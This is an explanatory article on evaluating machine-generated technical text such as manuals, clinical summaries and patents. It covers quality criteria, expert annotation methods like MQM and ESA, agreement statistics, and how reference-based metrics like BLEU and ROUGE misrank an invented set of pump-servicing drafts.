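# Evaluating machine-generated technical text: scoring faithfulness, errors and suitability with learned metrics

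## What is scored in technical text, and against what

Technical text is specialist writing that people rely on, such as a manual, a patent specification, a clinical summary or software documentation. Language models now draft all of these, and evaluation means deciding whether a draft is good enough to use. Traditionally, an expert reads the draft and rates it. Because experts are few and slow, researchers have built programs that score drafts instead, and much of the research on these programs is about how closely their scores follow experts' ratings.

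A score means little unless the reader knows which quality it measures and what the scorer compared the text with. A score of 0.9 could mean that the English is fluent or that the text agrees with an engineering drawing, and authors may report either simply as "quality". *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,334 papers on text generation from 2020 to 2025. In a sample of 50 read by hand, only 21–36% of the mentions of an automatic metric specified which quality the metric measures.

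### Readers who act on the text

An error in a manual can do more harm than a clumsy sentence in a news summary, because a fitter who reads a wrong torque value will tighten the bolt to it. The international standard for product instructions, IEEE's *Preparation of information for use (instructions for use) of products* (2019), describes such information as necessary for the safe use of a product and often necessary to meet legal obligations. Its scope runs from transport and assembly to repair and disposal. Fleischer points out in *Information for use of products* that the instructions are part of the product, so their quality is part of the product's quality.

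The danger in technical text often comes from a single wrong detail. *Automated Assembly Instruction Generation from CAD Models Using Grounded Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system that writes assembly steps from design files, and classes a wrong torque or a missed isolation warning as "an engineering defect, not only a fluency defect". In *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models*, the models summarised reports of thrombectomy, the mechanical removal of a clot in stroke patients, with hallucination rates of 23–25%. About 45% of the hallucinations concerned the side of the vessel, where writing "left" for "right" changes only one word in otherwise correct prose. The models included small ones such as Mistral-7B, and newer models probably make this mistake less often, but it is just as serious when they do.

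Many errors are harmless. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* covered 100 patient visits and found invented and missing information in drafts by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but individual errors had a low potential for harm on average. The number of errors is therefore a poor guide to how serious they are, and someone who knows the subject has to judge that.

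Few people can reliably spot errors in technical text. Celikyilmaz, Clark and Gao (2020) noted in *Evaluation of Text Generation* that human evaluation is especially slow and expensive when the task demands domain expertise. The specialists in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), who assessed answers to scholarly questions, concentrated on numeric details, tables and mathematics, and worried that believable inventions would mislead the general public. A layperson, for example, has no reason to doubt a wrong torque value that looks plausible. Automatic scores do not remove the need for expertise. *How2Everything* (2026) introduces a scorer for step-by-step procedures and presents it as a proxy. Where safety is at stake, an expert still has to review the procedure or someone has to carry it out.

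### Five qualities and three drafts

Take an invented instruction for servicing a pump. An expert has approved this version, which makes it the reference text:

> Isolate the pump. Tighten the four M8 bolts to 25 Nm in a cross pattern. Check the torque again after 24 hours.

Isolating a pump means cutting it off from power and pressure, and Nm stands for newton metres, a unit of torque. The source document, which is the material a draft should be based on, is the manufacturer's service sheet in this example. It states the same five facts: isolation, four M8 bolts, 25 Nm, cross pattern and recheck. A language model has produced three drafts.

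- Text A: "With the pump isolated, torque all four M8 bolts crosswise to 25 Nm, then recheck after one day."
- Text B copies the reference but says 35 Nm.
- Text C copies the reference but omits the first sentence.

*Faithfulness* is the degree to which the source documents support what the text says. Text B fails on it, because nothing in the service sheet supports 35 Nm. Text C passes, since every statement left in it has support.

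*Coverage* is the share of the required source content that the text contains. Text C fails on coverage because a fitter who follows it may open a pump that is still under pressure. Only missing content that was required lowers coverage. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, a study of hospital discharge instructions, counts a gap as an omission only if the missing information is clinically salient and necessary for safe and effective care. Similarly, a draft that leaves out the service sheet's revision history loses no coverage.

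*The QCET Taxonomy of Standard Quality Criterion Names and Definitions* (Belz, Mille and Thomson, 2025) distinguishes coverage of topics from absence of omissions. Text B is complete if we count topics, because it gives a torque, but not if we count content, because it lacks the 25 Nm. Counting content is the safer rule for technical text.

*Fluency* is grammatical, readable and natural wording, whether or not the content is true. All three drafts are fluent. Papers use the term differently. Belz and colleagues cite one that evaluated "fluency" without defining it, another that used it to mean grammar, and a third that used it to mean grammar together with correct logic. Their taxonomy, built from surveys of published evaluations, contains 111 distinct criteria.

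*Absence of errors* is freedom from mistakes in content, terminology, units or grammar that a reviewer can point to and count. It overlaps with faithfulness because some errors, such as "35 Nm", are also unfaithful, while others, such as "M8 blots", are not. Belz and colleagues distinguish criteria like this, where one can say exactly when a text is perfect, from matters of degree such as fluency, where a sentence with no mistakes might still read better.

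*Suitability* is fitness for the purpose, the readers and the document type. Text A is faithful, complete and free of mistakes, but a technical editor might still send it back because it mentions isolation as a condition already met, instead of instructing the reader to do it as a step, and packs three actions into one sentence. It would work very well as a message between two experienced fitters. Fleischer lists the seven requirements for information quality in the standard on product instructions: completeness, minimalism, correctness, conciseness, consistency, comprehensibility and accessibility. Several of these depend on who is reading.

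| | Faithfulness | Coverage | Fluency | Errors in what it says | Suitability as a service procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | 5 of 5 statements | 5 of 5 facts | good | none | doubtful |
| Text B | 4 of 5 statements | 4 of 5 facts | good | one, serious | unfit |
| Text C | 4 of 4 statements | 4 of 5 facts | good | none | unfit |

Real drafts can also be more accurate than they are useful. *LM-DSB* (2026) describes a system that writes daily safety bulletins for construction sites. In 40 expert evaluations, its bulletins averaged 4.10 out of 5 for factual accuracy but 3.50 for actionability, or how well they guide what workers do. The actionability ratings also varied more, with a standard deviation of 0.91 compared with 0.55 for accuracy. This could equally reflect differences between the bulletins or disagreement among the experts.

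*Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, an older evaluation from 2024, compared generated notes with physicians' own. Clinicians gave the generated notes 4.52 for correctness, 4.00 for completeness and 4.00 for readability, and gave the physicians' notes 4.90, 4.16 and 4.64. Completeness was among the model's lowest scores but was the closest to the physicians', while readability had the widest gap. Averaging the scores would have hidden these differences between qualities.

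### Faithful to the source, true in the world

A source can be wrong. If the service sheet contains a misprint and the bolts really need 35 Nm, Text B is true despite being unfaithful to the sheet, and Text A and the approved reference faithfully repeat an error. Comparing the texts with the source cannot reveal the misprint; someone has to check the bolt maker's data or ask an engineer. Belz and colleagues distinguish "relative factual accuracy", where the evaluator takes whatever the given source states as fact, from "factual truth", where the evaluator has to establish what is actually the case, which may mean settling contradictions between sources.

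The word "hallucination" blurs the difference between unfaithful text and false text. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) traces how its meaning grew from content not grounded in the input to fluent content that is wrong about the world. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) keeps two categories. It illustrates unfaithfulness with an article reporting that the US regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019 and a summary saying that the regulator rejected it. That summary is also false, so the example doesn't distinguish the categories. A summary that added a true fact missing from the article would distinguish them, because it would be unfaithful without being false.

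*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on such additions. It defines both criteria using entailment. A passage entails a statement if the statement must be true whenever the passage is. Under the faithfulness criterion, an answer is a hallucination if it contains any claim that the reference does not entail. Under the factual criterion, an answer is a hallucination only if it contains a claim that contradicts the reference or is specific and untrue. A correct answer with a true extra detail is therefore a hallucination under the faithfulness criterion but not under the factual one.

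In one study, a person labeled 900 answers from three small models to general-knowledge questions for factual correctness, and LLM judges then labeled the same answers under differently worded prompts. On the 300 answers from Mistral-7B, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with a faithfulness-style prompt flagged all 153 that the person had marked as hallucinated, but also 144 of the 147 that the person had accepted. With a prompt that spelled out the factual criterion, its false alarms fell from 144 to 40, but it missed 17 hallucinations. The same change reduced false alarms from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 only from 28 to 24, so even strong models interpret an ambiguous instruction differently.

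Faithfulness to the source is usually the more suitable criterion for manuals. Valjakka and colleagues limit their argument for the factual criterion to open questions with short reference answers, and accept that faithfulness is often the intended target where a document supplies the evidence. Technical drafting usually starts from such a document. If Text A added a strength class for the bolts, a reviewer with only the service sheet should flag it even if it were correct, because nobody responsible has approved it. The accuracy of the source must then be checked separately.

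### What a scorer reads and how it reaches a number

Some scorers, such as readability formulas based on word and sentence length, use only the text being scored. They can detect heavy prose but cannot distinguish Text B from the reference.

Source-based scorers check whether the text agrees with its source document. This can expose the 35 Nm without a reference text, though Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki (2025), in *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, caution that such comparisons are hard to apply to verbosity, incoherence or poor fluency.

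Reference-based scorers compare the text with one that an expert has written or approved for the same task. Every new task needs its own reference, and a sound draft, such as Text A, can lose points because its wording differs from the reference.

Scorers also differ in how they compute the score. A similarity metric applies a fixed formula to the words of two texts or to their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model uses to represent words. Text B keeps 21 of the reference's 22 words, so simply counting shared words gives it a nearly perfect score.

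A learned metric is a model trained on human ratings to output a quality score. COMET-QE, for instance, was trained on people's scores of translations and needs no reference translation. However, the method depends on large numbers of good ratings, which Ito and colleagues name as its main drawback.

An LLM judge is a general language model that is prompted to score or compare texts, without training on ratings for the task. It can be applied to any quality that a prompt can describe, but small changes in wording can shift its scores, and it tends to score longer texts higher.

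Any scoring method can be combined with any material given to the scorer, and the material can vary within one evaluation. In *Evaluating LLMs' Effectiveness on Real-World Consumer Device Repair Questions* (2026), an LLM judge scores correctness, completeness, practicality and, as a yes or no, safety. It is given an expert's solution only for correctness, so the completeness score relies on the judge's own knowledge of repairs.

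The boundaries between these categories are unclear. Entailment models, for example, learn from labelled pairs of sentences rather than ratings of quality, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that learned metrics and LLM judges are hard to separate in published work. Both count as quality predictors when their scores are meant to match an expert's. Yang and colleagues found LLM judges in fewer than 1% of papers before 2023 and in 46% in 2025, by which time human evaluation had fallen from 51% to 43%. Of the 679 papers that used an LLM judge, 254 compared it with human judgements.

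### Measuring agreement

Such comparisons use a few statistics. Suppose an expert scores four drafts 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a metric scores them 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4.

*Pearson correlation* measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1. Here it is 0.58 because the 0.9 is far from the line the other scores follow.

*Spearman correlation* is the same calculation on ranks, so only the order counts. The metric has swapped the top two drafts, which gives 0.80.

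*Kendall correlation* is the share of draft pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Here, five of the six pairs are right and one is wrong, so the correlation is 0.67. This is the third different figure from the same data, so a Pearson value from one study can't be compared with a Kendall value from another.

Agreement on labels needs to be corrected for chance. *Cohen's kappa* does this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If two reviewers each pass 90 of 100 drafts, they would be expected to agree on 82 verdicts by chance alone. If they actually agree on 90, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. In the study by Valjakka and colleagues, the two human annotators reached a kappa of 0.81, while GPT-5.4 with the faithfulness-style prompt scored 0.02 against the human labels on the Mistral answers.

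*Krippendorff's alpha* is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It also works with several raters, missing ratings and graded scales. For the two reviewers, alpha is 0.45.

The *intraclass correlation* is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the texts. If one expert rates four drafts 1, 2, 3 and 4 and a colleague rates each draft one point higher, the Pearson correlation is 1, but the form of the intraclass correlation that counts the offset as disagreement is 0.77.

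*Precision* is the share of a detector's alarms that are correct, and *recall* is the share of real cases that it finds. GPT-5.4 raised 297 alarms, of which 153 were correct, so it had a precision of 0.52, with a recall of 1.

The same two ratios apply to the pump drafts. Faithfulness is precision over the statements in the text, and coverage is recall over the five facts in the source. Text C has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.8, and Text B has 0.8 on both. These ratios weight every fact equally, so Text C scores higher than Text B even though it omits the fact that protects the fitter.

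## Collecting expert judgements

Experts decide whether omitting an isolation step is worse than misstating a torque value, and by how much. Researchers later test every automatic score against these judgements. Careless ratings therefore lead to wrong conclusions about both the quality of the drafts and the accuracy of the automatic scorers.

Most research on collecting expert judgements comes from machine translation. At the annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), people rate competing systems by comparing each translation with its source text. A reviewer can compare a draft manual with a service sheet in much the same way, but also needs a list of the content the manual must contain, because a technical writer selects from the source while a translator has to carry over everything.

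### Four formats

With a *rating scale*, the expert gives each quality a number. Li and Ouyang (2024), in *Explaining Relationships Among Research Papers*, asked 27 researchers to rate machine-written literature reviews on eight criteria. Each researcher judged eight versions written for a single paper whose references they knew well. The baseline version averaged 4.11 for fluency and 3.30 for coherence. Ratings are quick to give, but they don't show which sentences lowered the score, and two experts who both answer "3" may have different objections.

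In *Multidimensional Quality Metrics*, or MQM, the expert highlights every error and gives it a category and a severity. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) sets out a version for ranking translation systems. A major error is a mistake in meaning or grammar and carries a penalty of 5 points. A minor error is a smaller imperfection with a penalty of 1 point, or 0.1 if it only concerns punctuation. A neutral mark records a personal preference and has no penalty, while a segment (a sentence or paragraph) too garbled to analyse has a penalty of 25. Developers can use the marks to see what to fix, but the marks are less informative about the text as a whole, which can be free of marked errors and still not suit its reader.

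*Error Span Annotation* (ESA) omits MQM's error categories. The expert marks major and minor errors, using a special tag for missing content, and then scores the segment from 0 to 100 with the marks still in view. In *Error Span Annotation*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) tested the method on 13 English–German translations, one of them human. ESA and a new round of MQM each ordered 94.9% of system pairs the same way as an earlier, more thorough MQM campaign. The median time per paragraph was 49 seconds for MQM and 34 seconds for ESA. The MQM specialists also earned twice the hourly wage, so MQM cost nearly three times as much.

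ESA's single score can hide a trade-off between accuracy and fluency. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) had professional translators score the two separately for English–Russian translations. The best system scored higher than the human translation on accuracy (83.65 vs. 80.81) but lower on fluency (84.08 vs. 87.08). Their averages across the two scores were almost equal.

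In *pairwise comparison*, the expert says which of two drafts is better. The question is easy to answer, but ten drafts make 45 pairs. The answers also don't show how much better one draft is, or whether either is good enough. An engineer can pick the better of two instructions when both are unsafe. If the study does not compare every pair, a draft compared only with strong ones looks worse than it is.

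### Weighing errors

MQM points add up, so a longer text collects more of them. Kocmi and colleagues point out that repeating a passage with two major errors would double its penalty from 10 to 20, although the quality stays the same. Dividing by length fixes this:

penalty per 100 words = 100 × (5 × major errors + minor errors) / words

Text B has 22 words and one major error, the 35 Nm value, so its penalty is 22.7. Text A has 18 words and no factual errors. If the technical editor marks the isolation wording and the overloaded sentence as minor errors, Text A's penalty is 11.1 and it ranks higher. But if the editor considers the isolation wording a major error, because a fitter might skip the step, Text A's penalty rises to 33.3 and Text B ranks higher.

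Normalising by the length of the draft also makes a shorter draft score worse for the same errors. Text C, which has one major omission, scores 26.3, worse than Text B only because leaving out a sentence made it shorter. Dividing by the length of the source instead avoids this.

Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it best combined stable rankings with the ability to tell systems apart, so the weight does not measure harm. They also dropped the "critical" severity found in many MQM schemes because its meaning depends on context. For a service manual the context is known, and "critical" can mean an error that could injure someone or wreck the equipment if the reader follows the text.

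How much such errors count can reorder a whole batch. Take four invented drafts of 100 words each:

| Draft | Errors | Critical weighs 5 | Critical weighs 10 | Critical means rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 critical | 5 (first) | 10 (third) | rejected |
| Q | 7 minor | 7 (second) | 7 (first) | 7 (first) |
| R | 1 major, 4 minor | 9 (third) | 9 (second) | 9 (second) |
| S | 2 major, 3 minor | 13 (fourth) | 13 (fourth) | 13 (third) |

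If critical errors have the same weight as major ones, the only dangerous draft ranks first. Doubling the weight of critical errors lowers its rank but still leaves it ahead of draft S, which is clumsy and inaccurate but safe. Rejecting a draft outright is appropriate for errors that no amount of good writing can offset. Since a single mark can then decide the outcome, a second expert should confirm each critical error.

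The distinction between minor and major errors is also unclear. Popov and colleagues used five levels of severity, and more than a quarter of the errors their translators marked were at the middle level.

### Error categories for patents

General categories such as "accuracy" and "style" miss mistakes that only a specialist would recognise. In *PatentEval*, Zuo, Gerdes and colleagues (2024) based their error categories for patents on an official drafting manual and the errors they saw in generated text. They tested models on writing an abstract from a patent's claims (the numbered sentences that define what the patent protects) and on writing the next claim in a series.

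For abstracts, the categories of error are grammatical errors, irrelevant content, incomplete coverage, excessive length, contradiction of the claims, lack of clarity and ineffective summarisation, which often means copying a claim word for word. Claims need more categories. A claim is either independent, meaning it stands alone, or dependent, meaning it refers to an earlier claim and narrows it.

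| Group | Errors in a generated claim |
|---|---|
| Grammar | faulty grammar or repeated sequences; non-standard punctuation |
| Format | wrong claim number; an opening that does not fit the earlier claims; a misused linking phrase; too few elements, or elements without a logical connection |
| Dependency | dependent instead of independent, or the reverse; unclear or wrong reference to another claim; a dependent claim that hardly narrows its parent; an independent claim with the same scope as an earlier one |
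| Clarity | vague terms; "the lever" where no lever has come up before; several names for one part; an aim without a method |
| Brevity | padding; one complicated claim that should be several simple ones |
| Relevance | matter unrelated to the invention disclosed |
| Effectiveness | contradiction; repetition of an earlier claim without new scope |

A lay reader can't do this work, because a change to a linking phrase can look like a matter of style and still alter what the patent owner can forbid. A device "comprising" three parts may have more, while one "consisting of" three parts may not.

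A patent lawyer with more than 15 years of experience and a PhD student compared 416 pairs of texts, mostly from patents in physics and human necessities, and recorded the errors. Each pair contained texts from two models, or one model's text and the human original. The models, from GPT-2 derivatives to GPT-3.5, are now old, and the grammatical errors they made have mostly disappeared from newer models. The larger general models already made subtler errors, often rephrasing an earlier claim without making it more specific.

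### Judging long texts in small units

Reviewers find it hard to rate a long document as a whole. *LONGEVAL* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 162 papers on summaries of 150 words or more and found that 73% had no human evaluation of such summaries. It then compared two ways of judging faithfulness on 120 summaries of short stories and biomedical articles, with three annotators per summary. Annotators rate the whole summary in the coarse method, while in the fine method they mark each clause as supported by the source or not, and the score is the share of supported clauses.

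With fine scores, which average many yes-or-no answers, the standard deviation between annotators on a 100-point scale fell from 18.5 to 6.8 for the stories. For the biomedical summaries it fell from 11.8 to 7.3, and from 11.7 to 9.3 where the models could not copy long phrases from the source. A smaller spread does not necessarily mean better agreement, since an average of many answers varies less than a single rating. But the fine scores also gave narrower confidence intervals when correlated with automatic metrics, with the average uncertainty on the biomedical texts falling from 0.35 to 0.15. Both methods ranked the systems in the same order.

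Judging every clause takes time, so Krishna and colleagues also tested having each annotator judge only a random half of the clauses. Scores from half the clauses had a Kendall correlation of 0.78 to 0.89 with scores from all of them, but the spread between annotators grew by 30–40%. On the biomedical texts, ratings of the whole summary varied less than clause-by-clause ratings when annotators judged 30% of the clauses or fewer.

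Checking half the clauses may be enough to compare systems, but it is risky for approving a manual. If a draft contains one wrong torque value, an annotator who reads a random half of the draft has a 50% chance of not seeing it. If three annotators each check their own random half, there is still a one in eight chance that all of them miss it. Krishna and colleagues found no such problem because the summaries of the time were full of errors. Drafts from newer models have fewer errors, which makes sampling less safe. Safety-critical statements need a full check in any case.

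Annotators did not benefit from a common shortcut, in which software highlights source passages that seem to match a clause. Their accuracy at detecting planted errors was 92% with highlights and 93% without, and they took slightly longer with highlights. Most said they needed to read the whole source anyway.

### Several drafts on one screen

In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) changed ESA by showing annotators several translations of the same document side by side. Annotators still mark the errors in each translation and score it from 0 to 100, but now in steps of five. Unlike pairwise comparison, this gives absolute scores that can be averaged.

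Professional translators used it on ten English–Japanese translations of news, social media posts and videos, with one to four translations on the screen. They needed 77.8 seconds per segment with one translation on the screen, 53.7 seconds (31% less) with three, and 59.3 seconds with four. The average difference between two annotators' scores for the same translation fell from 20.0 points with one on the screen to 17.0 with three. Individual annotators did not become more consistent, as their own scores for a repeated translation differed by 9.7 points with one on the screen and 10.5 with three.

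Zouhar and colleagues recommend showing annotators three translations at once. But annotators marked only 1.5 errors per segment when they saw three translations, compared with 1.9 when they saw one, so part of the time saved may come from leaving errors unmarked. A stronger translation on the same screen lowered a translation's score only slightly, by about half a point on average.

For the pump instruction, the method is appealing because a reviewer who sees Text A and Text B side by side can easily notice the difference between 25 and 35. But the reviewer can't find an error that all the drafts share by comparing them, and so still has to check each draft against the service sheet.

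### Choosing and briefing experts

Who annotates can matter more than which format they use. Popov and colleagues repeated WMT's ESA evaluation of English–Russian translations with their own annotators, native speakers whose English they had tested. These annotators marked 3.34 errors per segment, compared with 0.65 for WMT's annotators. A third group, 13 professional translators who had passed an editing test and an interview, used a more detailed protocol and marked 4.66.

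The professionals' marks covered 90% of the errors that WMT's annotators had found, while WMT's marks covered only 21% of the professionals'. This suggests that the professionals marked more errors because they saw more problems, not just because they were fussier. The two groups differed in time as well as skill. The professionals spent a median of 6.3 minutes on a segment and WMT's annotators spent 34 seconds, which is too short to check a paragraph of specifications against a drawing.

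Laypeople also penalise good paraphrases. Freitag and colleagues included a human translation that linguists had reworded as much as possible. The original WMT evaluation had ranked it last of ten, but professional translators ranked it above every machine translation. A reviewer who looks for familiar phrases could similarly penalise Text A for rewording the approved instruction.

Judges need expertise in the specific quality they are rating. An engineer can confirm a torque value, but a technical editor or an experienced fitter can better judge whether the step is usable. Patent texts may require one person who knows both the law and the technology, or two people who share the work.

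A good briefing for annotators specifies the reader, the type of document and the source that counts as authoritative. It also specifies whether a true detail that the source doesn't support is an error, and gives an example of each error severity from the field. Zouhar and colleagues define scores by how much work the text still needs: 85–100 means little or no proofreading, 45–60 means the text is usable only after substantial revision, and 0–20 means starting again. In a small trial with one translation on the screen, clearer guidelines, a tutorial and these score descriptions reduced the average difference between annotators from 15.9 points to 13.4, though each segment took about 16 seconds longer. A pilot round in which all annotators score the same few documents shows where the instructions are still ambiguous.

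### Carelessness and professional opinion

When two experts disagree, one of them may have been inattentive, or both may have good reasons. Planted errors help identify inattentive annotators. Kocmi and colleagues replaced part of some translations with random words. ESA annotators scored the intact version higher in 86% of cases but marked the planted words in only 56%, while MQM annotators scored the intact version higher in 78% and marked the planted words in 76%. Random words are easy to spot, so a changed unit or tolerance would test a technical reviewer better. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, prefer to have every annotator rate the same set of ordinary texts, which shows whose ratings differ from the rest.

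Asking experts to rate the same text twice helps separate differences of opinion from noise, because an expert with a settled opinion should repeat it. Kocmi and colleagues' ESA annotators rescored the same documents two months after their first round, and the Pearson correlation with their own earlier scores was 0.40. The correlation between two different groups was 0.48. If professional convictions had caused most of the disagreement, annotators would have agreed with themselves far more than with others, so much of it was probably noise. In the contrastive ESA trial, however, annotators differed from each other about twice as much as from themselves, but they saw the repeats within the same document and may have remembered their first answers.

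Some experts are stricter than others. In Freitag and colleagues' study, the six raters' average penalties were within about 20% of the mean for English–German and 30% for Chinese–English. If each expert rates all the competing drafts of a document, their strictness affects every draft equally and does not distort the ranking.

Written reasons help with any remaining disagreement. Zuo and colleagues found that when human-written abstracts lost to generated ones, the usual fault was incomplete coverage. Yet a patent drafter may leave out keywords on purpose to make the application harder for competitors to find, so the applicant's lawyer would call skilful an abstract that a searcher would call deficient. Text A could divide an editor and a fitter in the same way. Averaging a 90 and a 50 gives a 70 that neither expert holds, and forcing a consensus also hides the dispute, so it is better to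 keep both scores and record whose needs each one reflects. When only one person judges each text, as in Li and Ouyang's evaluation, nobody can tell a mistake from a preference.

### How disagreement limits a predictor

Disagreement between experts limits how closely a predictor can match their scores. Suppose that each expert's score is the true quality plus a random error, and that the errors of different experts are independent and equally large. If two experts' scores correlate at r, a perfect predictor of the true quality will correlate with one expert's scores at the square root of r. For the ESA value of 0.48, this limit is 0.69. A predictor that reaches 0.65 therefore has almost no room left to improve, even if that correlation looks low.

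Averaging the scores of several experts raises the limit on how well a metric can be expected to correlate with them. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of k experts has a reliability of kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), where r is the correlation between individual experts. The limit is the square root of that reliability. When r is 0.48, three experts give a reliability of 0.73 and a limit of 0.86. Five give 0.82 and 0.91, so each further expert adds less.

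Ranking whole systems depends more on the number of texts. Freitag and colleagues estimated that 951 single ratings per system would produce an English–German ranking with an expected Kendall correlation of 0.9 with their own, and that Chinese–English would need 3,720. With a fixed budget, rating three consecutive sentences in many documents worked better than rating longer passages in fewer documents.

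Agreement varies with the field and the task, so the limit has to come from the same kind of text as the test:

- In professional translation, *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) gives the pairwise agreement of Freitag and colleagues' MQM raters as 0.584 for English–German and 0.412 for Chinese–English, where 1 is perfect. For marked errors, Popov and colleagues found an overlap of 59% between pairs of ESA annotators.
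- In biomedicine, the spread of 7.3 points in Krishna and colleagues' clause-by-clause judgements means that a predictor within about seven points of the average is already as close as a typical annotator.

These figures use different measures and cannot be converted directly into one another. Agreement on marked errors is especially hard to measure because annotators choose where each error begins and ends. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) therefore adds a version of Krippendorff's alpha designed for freely marked stretches of text.

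Lavie and colleagues measure human performance directly. Two people scored each translation for most of the languages at WMT in 2025, so one set of human scores can be ranked alongside the automatic metrics. A predictor can outrank that set simply by being more consistent, because its scores need not include the random error of a tired reader. This makes it a better estimate of the experts' average judgement, which is also what formal tests for replacing an annotator measure, but it does not show that the predictor detects errors experts overlook. If every reviewer missed an incorrect torque value, a predictor that correctly flagged it would receive a lower score.

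## Comparing the text with a reference: what similarity metrics show and miss

Once an expert has written a reference text, a program can compare any number of drafts with it in seconds, without new expert ratings for each draft. Lin's *ROUGE* estimates that judging the summaries from one evaluation campaign by hand, on a few simple questions about language and content, would take more than 3,000 hours.

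Similarity metrics are based on the assumption that a draft is better the more closely it resembles the reference. They differ in what counts as resemblance.

### Four formulas

**BLEU** dates from 2002 and comes from machine translation. It counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. The precision pₙ is the share of the draft's n-grams that also occur in the reference, and each n-gram in the reference can match only once. BLEU usually combines runs of one to four words:

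BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Precision alone would favour very short drafts, so the brevity penalty BP lowers their score. If the draft has c words and the reference has r, then BP = e^(1 − r/c) when c is smaller than r, and 1 otherwise. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) explains that BLEU adds up the matches over a whole test set before it computes the precisions. The formula is unreliable on a single short passage, because one precision of zero makes the whole score zero.

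**ROUGE** is a family of metrics for summaries. ROUGE-N is the share of the reference's n-grams that the draft contains. ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. For a reference of m words and a draft of n words:

R = LCS / m and P = LCS / n

ROUGE-L = (1 + β²) × R × P / (R + β² × P)

With β = 1, recall (R) and precision (P) have equal weight. The campaign that Lin worked on set β so high that only recall mattered. Under that setting, a draft that repeats the reference and then adds a false sentence still scores 1.

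Lin illustrates the role of word order with the reference "police killed the gunman". Both "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" share one two-word sequence with it, "the gunman", so ROUGE-2 scores them equally. ROUGE-L, which uses the longest common subsequence (LCS), gives them 0.75 and 0.5. But it also gives "the gunman police killed" 0.5, because the LCS can include either "the gunman" or "police killed", but not both.

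**chrF** applies the same idea to characters, so "isolated" earns partial credit for "isolate". P and R are the average precision and recall over runs of different lengths:

chrF = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

Language Weaver's *chrF (character n-gram F-score)* lists the metric's usual settings as runs of up to six characters and β = 2, which favours recall.

**BERTScore** compares embeddings instead of spellings. A language model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a vector that depends on the sentence around it. The metric then pairs each token with the most similar token in the other text, measured by the cosine of the angle between the vectors. For reference tokens x and draft tokens y:

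R = average over all x of the highest cos(x, y)

P = average over all y of the highest cos(x, y)

BERTScore = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

This helps with paraphrase. Zhang and colleagues give the example of the reference "people like foreign cars", for which BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars".

Raw BERTScores fall in a narrow range, so a score of 0.9 may be poor. Zhang and colleagues therefore calculate a baseline b, the average score of a million random sentence pairs, and rescale each score to (score − b) / (1 − b), which doesn't change how drafts rank. For example, if b were 0.85, raw scores of 0.95 and 0.90 would become 0.67 and 0.33.

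With the usual models, the BERTScore software cuts off any text after 510 tokens, according to PyPI's *PyTorch implementation of BERT score*. That is about a page, so anyone scoring a manual has to split it first.

### Scoring the pump drafts

The three pump drafts can now be scored against the approved instruction, with case and punctuation ignored. The reference has 22 words. Text B, which gives the wrong torque, also has 22 and shares 21 of them in order, so its recall, precision and ROUGE-L are all 21/22, or 0.95. Text C, which omits the isolation step, has 19 words, and all of them match. Its precision is 1, its recall is 19/22, and its ROUGE-L is 0.93.

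Text A is correct and has 18 words. Its longest common subsequence with the reference is "the pump four m8 bolts to 25 nm after", which has nine words. This gives a precision of 9/18, a recall of 9/22 and a ROUGE-L of 0.45.

The other formulas we can calculate by hand produce the same reversal. The last row adds a fourth draft, which copies the reference but moves "Isolate the pump" to the end, after the work on the bolts.

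| Draft | BLEU | ROUGE-L | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text A: correct, reworded | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Text B: 35 Nm instead of 25 Nm | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Text C: no isolation step | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Isolation step last | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.97 |

All three metrics rank Text A, the only safe draft, last. Its BLEU score is zero because it shares no four-word sequence with the reference. BLEU and chrF give their highest scores to the draft that puts the isolation step at the end, because moving a whole sentence breaks only the few sequences that cross its edges. ROUGE-L is stricter about order, but still gives that draft almost twice the score of Text A.

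Comparing a text with a single reference wrongly assumes that there is only one right wording. "Crosswise" and "in a cross pattern" mean the same to a fitter but share no whole word. To allow for such differences, Lin compares the text with several references and keeps the highest score. Suppose the editor also approves "With the pump isolated, torque the four M8 bolts crosswise to 25 Nm and recheck after 24 hours." Text A shares 14 words in order with this version, and its ROUGE-L rises from 0.45 to 0.78. Text A still ranks below Text B, and an expert has to write the second reference.

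Adding references can't correct the other assumption, that all words are equally important. The torque value is one of 22 words, so getting it wrong lowers the score as much as replacing "again" with "later". A formatting difference can lower the score more. If a copy of the reference reads "25Nm" without the space, 20 of its 21 words match and its ROUGE-L is 0.93, lower than that of the draft with the wrong torque.

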